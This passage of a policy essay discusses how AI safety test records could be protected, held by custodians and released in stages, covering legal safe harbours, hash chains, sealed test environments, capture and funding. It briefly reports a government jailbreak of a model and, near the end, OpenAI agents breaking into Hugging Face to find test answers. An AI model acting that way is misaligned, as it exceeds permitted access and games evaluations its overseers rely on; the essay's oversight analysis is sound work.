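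Congress could also reduce the risk of lawsuits over incident reports. The accident investigation rule seems a better model than the hospital law for records that outsiders need, because it allows reports to be published. A similar rule for AI could keep a report's conclusions out of damages suits while letting victims use the logs and other facts. The rule should not protect a company that hid a known danger or deleted evidence.

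Lawmakers should not remove privacy or weapons controls just to make safety records easier to publish. They could allow approved researchers to study transcripts under supervision, and companies could publish the results without the text. Trade secrecy needs a smaller change. A law could list facts that companies may never withhold as secrets, such as test scores, the share of attempts graded and the dates of incidents. Copyright is harder to address, because a description of training data that helps a safety researcher may also help an author sue, and the author may have a good case.

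Securities law probably needs no special exemption for AI, because a developer already faces much less legal risk from an honest account of a test and its limits than from a confident claim about a model's safety.

These changes would reduce legal risk, but companies would still need a reason to report. A pilot can avoid a penalty by reporting a mistake, but a company that keeps quiet about a near miss usually faces none. A safe harbour for AI would work better alongside a duty to report near misses. A company that reported within 15 days could get a reduced fine for the underlying mistake, instead of the full fine it would pay if it hid the event.

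## Bodies that could hold safety records and release them in stages

A company that won't publish a safety record today may still be willing to give it to someone else, especially if the law protects companies that do so. Under this arrangement, which lawyers call escrow, the recipient could keep the record safe and publish it later, when that would hurt the company less.

LHC collaborations manage without an outside body to hold their data. Each keeps its own data until the embargo ends and then releases them on CERN's portal, and it has no reason to alter or delete them in the meantime. An outside copy matters more for AI safety records, because a company with an embarrassing test result has a motive to change or remove it.

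Four kinds of organisation already receive AI safety records or soon will:

| Recipient | What it receives | Who sees it | What the public gets | Who pays | If the recipient or the company closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Member companies | General guidance | The industry | No published plan |
| Government testing institutes | Access to models, often before release | The institute's staff | Selected findings | Taxpayers | Another department would probably inherit the files |
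| Auditors under the White House accord | Not yet public | The auditor and the company | No promised report | Presumably the company | No published plan |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of some risks | State officials | Yearly anonymous summaries from 2027 | Taxpayers | The state has the reports, but the company's logs may disappear |

None of them has announced that it will keep complete records and publish them on a fixed date.

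### The Frontier Model Forum

Meserole (2026), director of the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that the Forum was an industry-supported non-profit with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety procedures. The Forum had also used its agreement to develop guidance and test data on questions that could help either a scientist or an attacker. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, and expected some of its tools to be too sensitive to publish.

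The full agreement is not public. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not tell whether anyone enforces it, but thought that a company's lawyers and press officers would be more willing to let researchers share work with rivals than publish it. That seems right, and it makes the Forum useful for spreading lessons among developers.

The Frontier Model Forum would be a poor choice to decide when the public sees a record, however. It defined the scope of sharing with its members' experts and lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. A custodian sometimes has to publish a record against a company's wishes, which is hard when that company is a member that funds the custodian.

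### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can test only what companies give it, and only for as long as they allow. In April 2026 it took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request, for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public had to take OpenAI's word about the safeguards it released, because AISI's result applied to an earlier version.

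The US government has published less about its testing. On 3 August the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or the starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy.

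### Auditors under the White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, signed an accord with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The accord originally had no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to:

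- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the dated commitments includes publishing the auditors' findings. A company could meet every deadline and tell the public only the auditor's name and the timetable for the controls.

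Two people at audit firms have asked for stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Their firms would gain from rules that keep out cheaper competitors, but their concern is reasonable because a company that chooses its own auditor can replace one that finds too many problems.

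### California's arrangements

Under California's SB 53, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and the office also receives the incident reports. The text of *SB 53* exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so a journalist can't get them through a records request. From 2027 the office must publish anonymized yearly summaries, according to ObjectSecurity's *CA SB 53*. A reader might learn that there had been four incidents but not whose models were involved.

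*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require incident reports but don't specify what evidence developers must keep. If a developer went bankrupt, the state would still have the developer's incident reports but might have no evidence to check them against.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published its assessment of the law, *Trust but Verify*, in November 2026. Singer and colleagues use the title phrase to describe the law's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. They call SB 53 a critical first step, but conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Without that information, officials would have to take much of what companies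 claim on trust.

California began to build the system in September, when the governor signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a register of evaluators (Johnson, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). A group of experts was due to recommend in November whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the companies with the most powerful models. Anthropic's chief executive promised on 12 September to keep outside evaluators permanently on site, and OpenAI's soon made the same promise (Tang, *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, 2026).

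### A release schedule for one evaluation

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can break into computer systems. The test has 200 tasks and the model tries each of them ten times, which produces 2,000 transcripts. Before releasing the model, the developer gives a custodian all the tasks, scoring code, settings and transcripts. The custodian could then follow this schedule:

| Time after the model's release | What the custodian releases | To whom | Reason for the delay |
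|---|---|---|---|
| None | Scores, settings and the result of every attempt, without the text | Everyone | No delay needed |
| 30 days | All tasks and transcripts, after screening | Vetted researchers | Removing private data and fixing security holes |
| 6, 12, 18 and 24 months | A quarter of the tasks each time, with their transcripts | Everyone | Writing new tasks to replace them |

The summary can come out immediately because a rival can't train a model on it and a new model can't learn the answers from it.

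The next delay has to be long enough for screening. At the average transcript length in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a person would need almost six hours to read one transcript and about 12,000 hours to read all 2,000. If an AI model read them first and marked 5% as doubtful, people would need about 600 hours to read those 100, or roughly a month for four people.

Companies would probably want records held for longer. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says a developer recovers much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. He was objecting to delays in releasing models, but those months are also when a company has most to lose from showing rivals how its model works.

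The difficulty is that researchers need the transcripts in the same months. If a model is its developer's newest for L days, researchers wait d days for the transcripts and their analysis takes r days, the findings arrive before the next model only if

d + r < L

OpenAI dated its card for GPT-6 Astra 3 September and its card for GPT-6.2 17 November, 75 days later. If the analysis took 30 days, researchers would have needed the Astra transcripts within 45 days to finish before GPT-6.2's card came out. With a 90-day delay, they would first have seen the transcripts on 2 December, two weeks after that card. Under CERN's rule of about five years, they would have waited until 2031.

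Late findings are still worth something. Businesses often keep using an older model, and its successor may have the same faults.

Vetted researchers could work on the custodian's computers and take away their findings but not the text. The vetting should depend on the project and the applicant's security precautions rather than on a list of well-known institutions, which could exclude outsiders like Liu.

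The later releases depend on when the developer retires the tasks. Retiring all 200 at once would leave the developer without a test, so the example replaces a quarter at a time. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that MLCommons does something similar with its safety benchmark AILuminate, keeping reserve prompts so that it can rotate them. Fixed dates also prevent a developer from avoiding release by never retiring its test.

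The custodian should choose each quarter at random, because the company would be tempted to choose the tasks that make it look best. A random quarter is enough to reveal many problems. If the scoring program judged ten of the 200 tasks wrongly, the chance that at least one of them is in the first batch is roughly

1 − (3/4)¹⁰ ≈ 94%

Some transcripts would have to stay closed for longer because they may describe a security hole that nobody has fixed. If biology tests were released on a similar schedule, their transcripts could include methods that should never be public. The custodian could publish how many transcripts it was holding back and why. The company would have to give permission for all these releases when it deposited the transcripts, so that nobody would need to find out who could still agree if the company later closed or changed owners.

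### Checking that a deposit is complete

A custodian can check that the files open and that the scores match the transcripts, but it can't tell from the files alone whether the company left any out.

Part of the solution is a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. If anyone changes even one letter of the file, the program produces a different string. The developer could publish the hash of its deposit on the day it releases the model. Two years later, a researcher could recalculate the hash to check whether her files were the same as those deposited.

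To guard against deletions before the deposit, the logging software can include each record's hash in the calculation of the next one:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone removes transcript 412, all the hashes after it stop matching. They could recalculate the hashes, but the new ones would not match the originals if the software had already sent those to the custodian.

The company could still run the whole test several times and deposit the best result. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If the company runs the test five times, the chance of at least one pass is

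1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

To prevent this, the company would have to tell the custodian about each run before starting it. An evaluator working inside the company might notice an unannounced run.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has proposed a way to let the public repeat the tests. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, starts from the problem that outsiders can't confirm that a tested model is the one they are using, or that a transcript is complete. The proposal has three steps:

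1. The developer publishes a hash of each version of a model as part of its name, and makes it possible to run that version so that the same input always gives the same output.
2. It runs the tests for the system card in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that protects its contents even from the machine's owner. The environment keeps complete transcripts and produces evidence of which software ran.
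3. It places an exact copy of the model in escrow with a release schedule fixed in advance. One possible condition for release is that public models are already more capable on every risk the developer tracks. Anyone could then rerun the tests and compare the results with the transcripts.

Before the release, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that this particular model had produced certain outputs, without revealing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

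Publishing a hash for each version would be useful even without the rest. With hashes, users of Google's Deep Think mode could have checked in February whether they were using Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model.

Releasing the model itself is a much bigger demand. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards and any competitor can study the model. A company might accept this for a model that it no longer sells, but probably not for one that still earns money. Agents are also harder to replay than chatbots. An agent that searched the web in August would find different pages if it were replayed in December, so the record would have to include everything that other computers sent it.

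The sealed environment is closer to practical use. On 27 August Google announced a test of its Gemini Flash Lite model in one. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the test, in which the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their prompts. MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute contributed prompts they had never published, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

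When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, their prompts passed through the other company's servers, where that company could have read them. A sealed environment removes that risk. It could also help keep records complete, because a company can't drop a transcript unnoticed if the evaluator has its own copy. But the environment used to test Flash Lite was a Google Cloud product, so the evaluators still had to trust some of Google's engineering. Flash Lite is also one of Google's smaller models, and sealing a test with hundreds of agents and many tools would be harder.

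Jake Taylor, who set up the US government's centre for AI standards, would rely more on public, standardised testing tools that anyone can use. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, gives the example of mathematics, where outsiders could check an AI system's proofs. Public tests have the advantage of needing no custodian. But while a proof remains valid even if a model has seen it before, a model can learn to pass a public safety test without becoming safer, so developers will also need some secret tests.

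### Capture and secrecy

Industry could gain influence over a custodian without breaking any rule, because few people have the expertise a custodian needs. The Carnegie report notes that, since completing their work on it, one contributor has gone to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California office that receives incident reports. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits, took part in Google's test. Its founder, Miles Brundage, previously worked at OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

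None of this shows that anyone's judgement was biased, and Brundage's experience presumably helps make his organisation useful. But a custodian's employees may also hope to work for one of the companies some day. Fixed release dates reduce this danger by leaving them fewer decisions that could favour a company. For audits, California could use its new register to assign evaluators to companies instead of letting companies choose.

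A government custodian would be less dependent on industry but more likely to keep records secret. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the US government is well placed to help because it has classified intelligence and secure computers. An agency with those advantages can also easily classify a result. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed the accord's deadlines with the companies.

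Secrecy is a particular problem when the government runs the test, because nobody else may have the transcripts. According to AISI, an international network of government institutes has agreed that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. The institutes could follow these principles in their own work by depositing their unclassified records with an outside custodian on the same schedule as companies. The custodian could at least publish a list of what officials had blocked, unless the law prevented that too.

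### Security and money

A store of unpublished tests, working attacks and perhaps whole models would attract thieves, and AI models might also try to break into it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because they had reasoned that it probably held the answers to their test. Tang concluded in *Has AI gone critical* (2026) that places that store tests and their answers become targets.

One protection is to encrypt the records and divide the key among five organisations in such a way that any three of them can open the files together. Suppose each organisation has a 5% chance of losing its part of the key to a hacker in a given year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that a hacker gets at least three parts is

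10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.1%

instead of 5% with a single holder. The real figure would be higher, because the organisations might all use the same faulty software, and researchers need decrypted copies to work with. Dividing the key also protects the records if an organisation closes, as long as several hold copies of the encrypted files. Two of the five could disappear and the other three could still open everything.

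The organisations also need an income. OpenMined thanks the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving for its support, and the Forum depends on industry. Either source of money could end, and a company could stop paying after a release it disliked. A law could require companies to pay. A custodian employing 20 people at $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year, or about $830,000 for each of the six companies in the accord. That is about 0.004% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

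The company should pay the fee for the whole period of storage when it deposits the record. BABAR's physicists are looking for money now, long after the laboratory that ran their experiment stopped supporting it. If an AI company paid for ten years in advance and went bankrupt in the third, the custodian would already have the money for the other seven.
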